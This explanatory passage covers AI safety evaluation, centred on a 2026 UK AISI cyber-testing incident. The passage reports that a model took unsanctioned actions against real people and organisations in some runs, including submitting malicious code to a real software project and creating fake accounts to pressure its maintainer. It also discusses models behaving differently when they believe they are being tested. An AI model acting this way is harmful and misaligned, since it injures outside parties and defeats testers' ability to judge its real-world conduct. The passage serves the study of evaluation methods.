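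A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. In the July 2026 incident, UK AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Even if the runs were independent, nine out of 43 would be consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent.

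Järviniemi and colleagues found that, in the simulated repeats, the model often concluded for invalid reasons that its targets were part of the simulation. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think no real people are involved. This is sound advice because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a test could do the same when deployed.

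However, its stated belief may not explain its behaviour. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or just better at recognising this sort of test, and repeating the test would not show which. Testers need scenarios that the models can't distinguish from real use, or records of what the models do in real use.
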